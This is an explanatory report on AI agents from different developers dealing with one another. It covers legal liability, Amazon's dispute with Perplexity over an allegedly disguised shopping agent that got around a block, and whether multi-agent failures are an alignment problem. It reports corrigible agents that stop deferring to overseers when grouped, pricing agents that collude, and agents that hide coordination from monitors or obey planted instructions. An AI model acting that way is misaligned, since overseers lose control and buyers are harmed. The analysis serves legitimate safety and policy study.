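Published accuracy figures can't be used directly in this calculation. LLMmap chose the right model out of 42 in 95% of cases. If its errors were spread evenly over the 41 wrong answers, it would wrongly report any given model about 0.12% of the time, and a positive result for a model with a 2% share would be correct about 94% of the time. But errors probably cluster on close relatives, such as two versions from the same developer. The test would then identify the developer more reliably than the version, but a tester needs the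 version to look up earlier joint-test results.

*AgentTrace* chooses from a list of known models, so it always misidentifies an agent whose model is missing from the list because it is unreleased or was forgotten. Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. A second independent positive would raise the probability that the identification is correct from 28% to 88%, but if unusual instructions caused an error the first time, they will probably cause one again.

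### What happened when agents did not announce themselves?

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity began over an undeclared agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for the user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered Comet's browser label for this purpose.

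Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon, but the order never took lasting effect, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, reasoned that the hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and that here the user does so, using the assistant as a tool. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers.

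In its narrow ruling, the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or whether a company with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access. The outcome could therefore differ for an agent that browses from its company's own servers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face legal trouble. Amazon asked for a rehearing, and on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

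Amazon then turned to contract law, since the court had said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers accepted. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Meta had first been asked to remove Amazon from Muse. Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

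The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. There seems to have been no ruling on the contract claims by early December. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

Amazon evidently recognised both agents even though neither identified itself, so a large site can sometimes spot an agent and the product it belongs to. Amazon also knew the people the agents were acting for, who were customers with Amazon accounts. The public dispute is about whether an agent must identify itself and whether a site may refuse it, and it has hardly touched on which model each agent used.

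### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Amazon argues that a site must be able to recognise agents to monitor them and restrict harmful ones. Kaba's letter cites reports that planted instructions could make Comet steal data. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon called site owners the "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. The argument has some merit, because a shop that discovers a dangerous flaw in one company's agent needs a way to refuse that agent. But the appeals court found Amazon's own evidence of danger weak. Only one of the security risks in the Amazon expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

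The main objection is that a company could use the declaration to shut out rivals. Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus, and the court noted that an honest label would let Amazon block Perplexity's assistant. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity warned in its appeal that platforms could block competing tools that their own users had chosen. A know-your-agent scheme could also exclude newcomers, since someone who runs an open-source agent at home has no company to register it.

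McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, supported Perplexity on behalf of several groups, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They oppose using hacking law against tools like Perplexity's. They don't argue against requiring such tools to identify themselves, but several of their examples bear on that question too. They cite an estimate that obstacles to airfare comparison cost US travellers $7.3 billion a year. They also describe how ProPublica's journalists used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. If the software had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it different results. Researchers who send automated inquiries to test for racial discrimination would face the same problem.

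Identifying the agent can also put the shopper at risk. If her agent used the same identifier everywhere, shops could link her purchases and build a profile of her. If it named its model, a dishonest seller could target agents whose models fall for tricks that others resist. Users also face legal risk. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could accidentally break a site's terms unless they check for permission at every site they visit. He also accepts that sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

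Less disclosure could still provide much of the benefit. An agent could declare that it is an AI and provide a contact for its operator, while the operator keeps the shopper's name private unless a fraud investigation or court case requires it. The shop would have someone to call about a faulty agent without learning who the shopper is or which model she uses. A dominant site could still exclude rivals by refusing their agents, so a separate rule is needed on when it may do so.

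No such duty would stop an agent that lies. A request without an agent's signature looks like one from a person with an ordinary browser, so a site that wanted to catch undeclared agents with certainty would have to make people prove that they are human. Every visitor would then lose some privacy, including those who have never used an agent.

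## Who is liable when harm arises between different developers' agents?

When a deal between two companies' agents goes wrong, the companies that deployed the agents usually bear the loss, because contract law treats an agent's actions as those of the company using it. The developers may have to pay if somebody is injured. But a claimant must usually show that an agent was defective or that somebody was careless, and an interaction effect may cause harm without either.

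Suppose a bicycle shop's purchasing agent deals with a wholesaler's agent that runs on another developer's model. They sign an order for "40 bicycles at $50, monthly, 12 months". The shop's agent interprets this as 40 bicycles for $2,000, paid in twelve monthly instalments. The wholesaler's agent interprets it as 40 bicycles every month for a year, which is 480 bicycles for $24,000. The shop had told its agent to order at most 40 bicycles at a time and pay at most $50 each, and the wholesaler had told its agent never to sell below $45. Each agent followed its instructions under its own interpretation of the order.

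The shop discovers the difference when the first invoice arrives, after the wholesaler has ordered all 480 bicycles from its factory. The 440 unwanted bicycles will each resell for $25 less than the order price. The shop loses $11,000 if it has to take them; otherwise, the wholesaler bears most of that loss.

### Does the shop have to take the bicycles?

The two agents can make a binding contract. Almost every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the relevant rule, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The Act leaves the meaning of those terms to ordinary contract law. It also lets a company avoid being bound by an erroneous message if both sides had agreed on an error check and only the other side skipped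 it. A rule that agents must confirm the total price might count as such a check, but the shop and the wholesaler had no such rule.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade law commission, takes a similar approach in its guide to the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an agent's action to the person who uses the agent for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. This attribution doesn't determine who must pay.

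An optional article could help the shop. It bars the wholesaler from relying on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected its agent's action and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. If the shop had never bought more than 50 bicycles in a year, an order for 480 should have looked odd. But no employee of the wholesaler saw the order before the agents signed it. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on what a company "knows" when its software acts alone, but left the matter to judges.

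Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority based its decision on what the programmer had known. Because he had not known of any mistake, it held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model because nobody programmed how it interprets a word such as "monthly".

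The shop could also argue that there was never a contract. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, a buyer and a seller agreed on cotton from a ship called Peerless, but each meant a different ship of that name. The court let the buyer refuse the cotton. The argument works only if both readings of the order were about equally reasonable. If bicycle wholesalers normally use "monthly" for deliveries, the shop will probably lose.

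Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance what happens when their agents make a mistake. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for such agreements, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

Contract law offers the shop less help against the developers. The shop has no contract with the wholesaler's developer, and its contract with its own developer may exclude liability for such losses. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that companies building products on another company's model may be unable to recover from the model's developer the compensation they owe their own customers.

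### Was anyone negligent?

A claim in negligence doesn't require a contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, concluded in 2026 that English courts can apply these principles to AI. Its conclusion isn't binding, but judges will probably take it seriously.

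The shop would struggle to establish a duty of care. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable uses, while a company that builds a narrow product on the model is more likely to owe one. English and US courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses between strangers, so the shop would find it hard to recover the $11,000 from either developer.

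Foreseeability may be easier to establish. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, calls it central to tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and notes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Nobody could have predicted this exact misreading, but courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Researchers have now published warnings that agents can read the same field differently, so developers will find it harder to claim that such errors surprised them.

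Causation is also fairly easy to show here. If either agent had stated the total price, the other could have noticed the difference, so each omission passes the usual test that the harm would not have happened without it. That test fails when hundreds of agents flood one seller and removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English law can then accept a "material contribution" to the damage. But this principle applies only to parties that breached a duty.

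The hardest question is therefore whether anyone breached a duty. A developer that thoroughly tested its agent in isolation may have done everything the industry normally does. The shop may itself have been careless, since it let an agent sign orders without a person checking the total. A court could reduce its damages for that.

The law is even less settled for those outside the contract, such as a carrier that bought an extra van for the monthly deliveries. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the taskforce left open how a contract dividing risk between two parties would affect negligence claims when several AI agents cause harm. A&O Shearman adds that courts may be unable to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless tort law develops further.

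### What if somebody is injured?

Suppose the wholesaler's agent gives a bicycle's load limit in pounds, as 220, without stating the unit, and the shop's agent takes it as kilograms. The shop's agent recommends the bicycle to a customer who weighs 120 kilograms. The real limit is about 100 kilograms, so the frame breaks and he is hurt.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) could help him. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers, who must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they took every care. It covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the shop recover its $11,000.

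The customer must show that an agent lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the agent, including connected ones. The customer could therefore argue that a shopping agent should cope with sellers that use pounds. No court has yet decided whether a stranger's agent counts as a product used together with the shop's.

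The developers would have several replies. The wholesaler's agent is probably not a component of the shop's, because a manufacturer doesn't take responsibility for another product merely by making a connection possible. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a misread number is only information. Finally, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence weakens as joint tests become more common, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what one developer knew.

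If the customer shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely.

If both agents are defective, their developers are *jointly and severally liable*, so the customer can claim all his damages from either one, which can then seek a contribution from the other. If damages are $100,000 and one developer is bankrupt, the customer can collect the full amount from the other instead of only half. But if a court finds neither agent defective, he cannot recover from either developer under the directive and would need another claim, perhaps against the shop.

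These rights may not be available everywhere on time. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had completed the necessary national laws: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. A directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law, so a claimant in a late country may have to rely on older rules. National laws will also differ. Finland, for example, won't let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable.

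### What if the wholesalers' agents keep prices high?

Suppose competition would have brought the price down to $44, but four wholesalers' agents learned to match one another at $50. The shop would overpay by $6 a bicycle, or $2,880 for 480.

The main US and EU rules against cartels require some form of agreement or coordination. A company that merely watches a rival's public price and matches it generally doesn't break them, although agents can keep prices high this way. A shop that overpaid as a result would then have no claim, even if an economist could clearly show the overpayment.

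If the agents had instead exchanged messages and agreed on a minimum price, the shop would have a much stronger case. In the United States, it could claim three times its loss, or $8,640, from any one of the four wholesalers. The wholesalers might reply that no employee knew of the agreement. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a company could not escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system. But that law concerns contracts, and courts have not yet settled whether companies can use this defense when their AI agents form a cartel.

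In *Eturas* (2016), a booking system shared by travel agencies sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies had colluded if they knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it. A court applying this reasoning to AI agents might ask whether a company knows about every message its agent receives.

### What can the companies' records prove?

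In the bicycle dispute, both companies have the same signed order, and neither can see how the other's agent interpreted it. The shop's log may contain a note from its agent that the total is $2,000, while the wholesaler's log contains a production plan for 480 bicycles. Even matching the logs can be difficult, because companies often use different labels for the same customer or agent.

Fortune lists five requirements for records to be reliable across companies. The records must tie the user's account to a particular agent and task, set limits for that task, and link every step of the transaction. Software must check each action before it happens, and any later change to a record must be detectable. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced by Senator Mark Warner in July 2026, would require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would not expressly require a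 chain of evidence joining the records of all the companies involved.

Two companies could build such a chain with hashes. If *mᵢ* is the *i*th message and *H* is a hash function, each entry in the record contains

*hᵢ* = *H*(*mᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁).

Both companies sign each *hᵢ* and keep a copy. If the wholesaler later altered the third message, every hash from the third onwards would no longer match the one the shop had signed.

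This chain would prove what the agents wrote but not how they understood it. Each agent could therefore also record its reading of the deal before signing, such as "total commitment: $2,000". To keep the reading private, the agent could share only a hash of it combined with a secret random number, then reveal the reading and the number if there was a dispute. A court would then know that the agents had disagreed from the start and that neither company had invented its reading afterwards. Comparing the two totals before signing would be better, because it would prevent the dispute.

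Google's AP2 records would settle what the shop had approved and which terms the wholesaler had signed. If the shop had approved a single payment of $2,000, the payment checks should also block the second month's charge. But the wholesaler could still sue for the money, and a judge could not tell from the records which meaning of "monthly" was correct or who should bear the loss.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts treat the log of exchanges between a person and an agent as the main evidence. A judge could use the log to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent should check its limits and keep records suitable for an investigation. For the bicycle order, a judge would need both agents' logs and might find that neither agent had departed from its task as it understood it.

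According to A&O Shearman, English courts can treat a claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant's poor records caused the uncertainty. Experts could rerun the negotiation with different instructions to see what would have prevented the loss, if both developers still had the same models and made them available.

### Why might neither developer test?

Liability is supposed to make companies prevent harm, but splitting the damages can leave each developer with too little reason to test. Suppose agents from two developers, A and B, cause an expected joint harm of $20 million. Each developer can spend $6 million on testing, which cuts the harm by $10 million. Both tests are worthwhile, since together they cost $12 million and prevent $20 million in harm. But if courts split the damages equally, each developer's $6 million test saves it only $5 million. The table shows each developer's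 total cost in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 11, 5 |
| A does not test | 5, 11 | 10, 10 |

A and B each save 1 by not testing, whatever the other does, so neither tests and each pays 10. If both tested, each would pay 6.

An unequal split doesn't solve the problem. A developer that pays a share *s* of the damages tests only if

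10*s* ≥ 6, which means *s* ≥ 0.6,

and two shares of at least 60% would add up to more than 100%. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a more general version of this result in 1982. Joint and several liability also changes little when both developers can pay, because the one that pays first can recover the other's share. It mainly protects the victim.

A negligence rule could do better if courts treated a failure to test as careless and made only careless developers pay damages. A developer that tests would then pay 6 for its test and no damages. A developer that doesn't test would pay 10, either as its half of 20 if the other didn't test, or as the whole remaining harm if the other did, so both would test. This supports Ramakrishnan's qualified defence of negligence as a basis for holding developers of general-purpose models liable. But the rule works only if courts know how much testing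 is reasonable and can check whether each developer did it, and no accepted standard exists yet for testing agents against other developers' agents.

Real developers may have even less reason to test than the table suggests. In the bicycle dispute, the shop or the wholesaler bears the $11,000 and the developers probably pay nothing, so the law gives them almost no reason to spend 6. They may still worry about losing customers.

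### Which remedy would work best?

The most direct solution is to make each developer pay for the full harm, without a right to recover half from the other. Testing would then cost each developer 6 and save it 10, so both would test. But together the developers would pay twice the loss. If the victim received all of it, some companies might stage bad deals between their own agents, so the extra money would have to go elsewhere, perhaps to a public fund. Developers might also keep their agents away from unfamiliar counterparties, even when dealing with them would be worthwhile.

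*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes a more moderate rule for the United States. Deployers and users who negligently cause a single, indivisible harm with generative AI would be jointly and severally liable. The proposal is a response to evidence that mock jurors shifted some of the blame from the AI system to its user, which could reduce a victim's compensation. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some environmental harms. The paper accepts that the rule may slow deployment. The rule would not cover the bicycle deal if nobody had been negligent.

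Legislators could instead make deployers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. Victims can usually identify a deployer more easily than a developer, and deployers can take some simple precautions. The shop, for example, could have refused any order that didn't state its total price. But a deployer cannot retrain the model, and a small shop may not be able to pay. Strict liability also doesn't determine which deployer caused the loss in a deal between two agents. Critics argue that it would discourage innovation. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that many scholars reject tort liability for AI developers and deployers altogether, often because they regard AI as uniquely disruptive.

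Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims are paid. An insurer that covered both developers would also have reason to fund their tests, because it could spend 12 to avoid claims of 20. If each developer had its own insurer, the insurers would face the same incentive problem as the developers.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance of losing $11,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, worth $1.1 million, and the total will rarely exceed $1.4 million. If all the shops use the same model and a faulty update causes every loss at once, the expected total is still $1.1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $110 million. Insurers also have little claims history for setting prices.

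Platforms where agents meet could take on some responsibility. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that an agent may pick up harmful strategies from thousands of others, so that nobody can trace the harm to one person's choices. It argues that letting agents interact without restriction is itself a safety decision by the operator, and that courts should ask whether the operator took reasonable care. A marketplace could keep one combined record of each deal and require agents to confirm the total price. These measures would probably have prevented the bicycle dispute at little cost.

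Platform operators could use safety as an excuse to exclude newcomers and rivals. Platform duties also wouldn't help if the shop's agent had found the wholesaler on the open web. In that case, strict liability for deployers, backed by insurance, would give victims a better chance of payment than a negligence claim against a developer. But it would give developers less reason to test, unless insurers charged lower premiums for agents that had passed joint tests.

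## Is this a distinct alignment problem or ordinary systemic risk?

Most failures that occur when different developers' agents interact look like ordinary systemic risk, the danger that comes from the way a system's parts depend on one another. Some are also failures of *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, because agents can influence each other's behavior. The distinction affects who should act, because developers can improve alignment by retraining their models, while regulators, exchanges and standards bodies usually manage systemic risk.

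### Why does white-box access make some researchers optimistic?

Nora Belrose set out the "white box argument" in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against halting AI development. She and Quintin Pope expanded the argument later that year in *AI is easy to control*, where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

The argument is an analogy between training an AI and raising a child. Parents can't observe most of what happens among the 86 billion neurons in a child's brain. They can only set an example, reward, and punish. Children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told, but most people still turn out reasonably well. Developers should be able to do better, because they can read and change every weight in a model.

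They mostly do this through *gradient descent*. The developer chooses a measure of error *L*, such as how often a shopping agent reveals its budget. An algorithm works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, and training then adjusts all the weights *w* at once:

new *w* = *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where ∇*L*(*w*) is the list of those effects and *η* sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times. Belrose argues that a model can hardly trick this process, because a secret plan to harm people would also be in the weights. Such a plan does nothing to reduce the error, so training would tend to remove it. Developers can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which nobody can do with a person.

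*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and knowing what goes on in them. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, adds that an aircraft's designers could soon explain why it pitches left in thin air, while explaining why a language model chose one word over another might take decades. This objection applies more to predicting a model's behaviour than to changing it, since gradient descent works even if nobody understands the weights. Belrose answered in the comments on Byrnes's post that her argument requires only some training method that acts directly on the weights, and doesn't depend on future AI resembling today's language models.

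### How far does the argument reach?

Gradient descent reduces only the error that someone measures. When a shopper's agent buys from a shop's agent, the error *L*(*a*, *b*) depends on the weights of both models, *a* for the shopper's agent and *b* for the shop's. The shopper's developer can adjust *a* but not *b*, and the best *a* may change if the shop switches to another model.

An agent could also try to influence how its counterparty learns, for example by rewarding fair offers and refusing unfair ones. Akbir's *Why multi-agent safety is important* describes research on this approach, called *opponent shaping*. When he wrote, it worked only if the agent's developer knew the opponent's weights or how the opponent learned. A rival developer would normally keep both secret.

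White-box access therefore covers an agent's own dispositions, such as whether it keeps a budget private or obeys strangers. It covers the outcome of a sale only to the extent that those dispositions determine the outcome. Byrnes adds that even if controlling AI were technically easy, some people would not bother, and others would deliberately build agents that pursue a goal at any cost. A well-controlled agent would still have to deal with the agents these people build.

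### What is the case for a distinct problem?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents into three types. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, as when two warehouse robots block each other's way. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high.

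The report leaves out risks that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, including the problem of aligning it. It argues that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals want different things. If two shops both need a wholesaler's last ten bicycles, perfectly loyal agents may compete harder for them than careless ones would.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch took this idea to an extreme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He imagined companies whose AI managers trade mainly with one another. Without any single system planning it, competition pushes people out of more and more decisions, until the automated economy uses up resources that people need to survive. Even if an AI manager aligned with its company's owners warned them, and they believed the warning, they could still fear that a rival would take their business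 if they slowed down.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that exchange skills and services. If those agents came from several companies, no single developer could inspect or retrain the whole network. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), also from DeepMind, proposes designing markets for agents deliberately, including how closely those markets connect to the human economy. Both papers describe a problem that goes beyond one model's alignment, but many of their remedies, such as audits and reputation systems, come from ordinary economic life.

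Akbir describes how alignment could weaken after release. Suppose a nearly aligned agent meets another that produces more energy by slightly damaging the environment. The first agent copies the successful method, which changes what it treats as acceptable. The second agent then copies the first, and both become less aligned. Neither model's weights have changed, so a developer that examined only the weights would find nothing new.

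### Can agents that accept correction form a group that does not?

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that two agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible together. It builds on a one-agent game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017.

The agent is considering an action worth *u* to everyone, but is unsure what *u* is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait for a person to decide. The person knows *u* but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

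e^(*u*/*β*) / (e^(*u*/*β*) + 1),

where a higher *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Waiting protects against a harmful action, but the person may also block a good one.

The agent counts as corrigible if it expects to do at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. Suppose its belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that it is corrigible exactly when

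|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*).

An agent defers only when it is unsure. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, it waits when its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, again with *σ* = *β* = 1. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

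| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent's expected profit is higher if it waits for approval (0.49) than if it launches its campaign without approval (0.48). But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 would do worse by going back to waiting (−0.18 against −0.10). Both launching is the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone, yet both have lower expected profits than if they had both waited.

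The reason is that each agent now has to consider what its campaign adds to the other's. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's contribution is

(0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) − *u*₂ = 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

Its expected value is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 and its variance is 0.32, so agent 1 would wait only if the expected value were 0.16 or less. Agent 1 is confident that its own campaign should replace part of a bad one, and it doesn't want to risk the manager approving only the other.

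### How much does that result prove?

Corrigibility carries over to a group of any size when the agents' payoffs simply add up. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because a small departure from it can break the result. Suppose running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. Once the other agent launches, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so it stops waiting. An agent that expected 0.2 would still wait. The result is therefore less fragile for agents that are well within the limit, and a developer could aim for such a margin.

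The result also depends on agents that wait only because they expect a better outcome from waiting. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting. An agent could instead treat deference as more important than its task, and it would then have no reason to act early just because another agent might. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of values meant to guarantee this priority for one agent and any agents it creates, but the guarantee doesn't extend to agents built by others.

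The paper's main model has one overseer, and the agents choose at the same time without communicating. Two rival companies would have different overseers with different interests. An earlier version of the paper illustrates this with two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each nation gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2.

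If a system thinks the other will act with probability *q* and otherwise wait, its expected payoff is 6 − 4*q* from waiting and 4 − *q* from acting, so it should act if *q* is above two thirds. The situation is stable if both systems wait or both act, so the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. Each nation could use white-box access to make its own system always wait, but the other nation would need some way to verify that. Agrawal and colleagues offer this example as an illustration, separate from their formal results.

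*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies agents that can always ask a person for supervision. In one case, a defending agent faces an adversary, and whether it asks depends on its beliefs about the game and the person's judgement. This supports the idea that another agent can change whether deferring to a person looks worthwhile. None of these models shows how often real language-model agents would behave this way.

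### What is the case for ordinary systemic risk?

People already manage systems, such as aviation, whose parts come from companies that do not fully trust each other. Airliners from different makers carry collision-avoidance equipment that coordinates by radio to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew followed its equipment's instruction to descend, while the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend even though its equipment called for a climb. The collision could have happened without a defect in either aircraft's equipment. Aviation authorities later made it clearer that crews should follow the equipment when it conflicts with a controller.

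Most failures between AI agents have human counterparts. Companies formed cartels and misread contracts before they had software. Hammond and colleagues accept that the factors behind multi-agent failures, such as private information and feedback loops, are not specific to AI. They argue that AI changes both the form these failures take and the possible solutions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for policies based on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. On this view, useful measures don't require a complete theory of how agents interact. Spending limits, incident reports and circuit breakers can reduce damage from failures that nobody predicted in detail.

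Reid and colleagues largely agree, writing that the barrier to safe operation is increasingly governance readiness, meaning whether an organisation's controls can keep up with its agents. But they also compare several multi-agent failures to the malfunctions that AI safety researchers worry about. An ordinary company's risk manager would have little experience with their examples, which include agents that hide their coordination from monitors, messages that drift until humans can't understand them, and groups of agents that copy themselves and take over shared infrastructure.

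The comparison with aircraft and power grids is also weak because language models are much less predictable than brakes or solar inverters. Engineers can usually describe how those parts will respond, and they use that knowledge to set limits for the whole system. Markets have always had to cope with unpredictable people, but models, unlike people, can be copied. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. A safeguard that works when a few traders panic may therefore fail when a million copies make the same mistake.

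### Would perfect control of each model have prevented the failures?

One way to test both views is to imagine that every developer fully understands its own model and can give it any disposition, but still sees other companies' agents only from outside. If a failure would still occur, better white-box methods are not enough to solve it.

| Failure | Could one developer prevent it alone? | What else might it need? |
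|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks its spending limit or grabs the first offer | Yes | Nothing |
| An agent obeys planted text and passes it on | Yes, for its own agents | Protection in other developers' agents |
| Sellers' agents agree on a minimum price | Its own agent can refuse | Refusal or enforcement elsewhere |
| Sellers' agents match high prices without messages | Its own agent can undercut | A reason to give up a customer's profit |
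| Agents lie while haggling | Its own agent can be honest | A way to stop liars gaining an advantage |
| Two agents read "monthly" differently | Often, by restating the total | Agreed meanings for less obvious terms |
| Robots yield to opposite sides | No | A shared convention |
| Many companies' agents pause or rush to one seller at once | No | Somebody who can slow the whole market |

Perfect control by each developer over its own agents would prevent more harm than the case for a distinct problem might suggest. Agents that stay within their limits, ignore planted instructions and check the total price would avoid many of the losses in earlier experiments and examples. Developers could make much of this progress without access to a rival's weights.

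The warehouse robots show the limits of what a developer can achieve by controlling only its own model. Let *H*(*a*, *b*) be the harm when one developer chooses disposition *a* and another chooses *b*. A developer can solve the problem alone only if some *a* keeps *H* low for every *b* it might meet. No *a* does this when some robots yield to the left and others to the right. A developer with perfect control over its robots could make them follow either convention, but it would still need to know which one its rivals had chosen.

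A developer could train its agent to price competitively, but a shop that earns more when all sellers keep their prices high would have little reason to use that agent. Better knowledge of the model would not change the shop's incentive, nor could it give both the buyer and the seller a larger share of the same surplus.

The failures that remain after the test mostly come from missing conventions, conflicting interests and no one being able to see the whole market. Regulators and standards bodies already deal with these problems, so the test supports the systemic-risk view. White-box access still helps, because once companies agree on a convention, each can train its agents to follow it.

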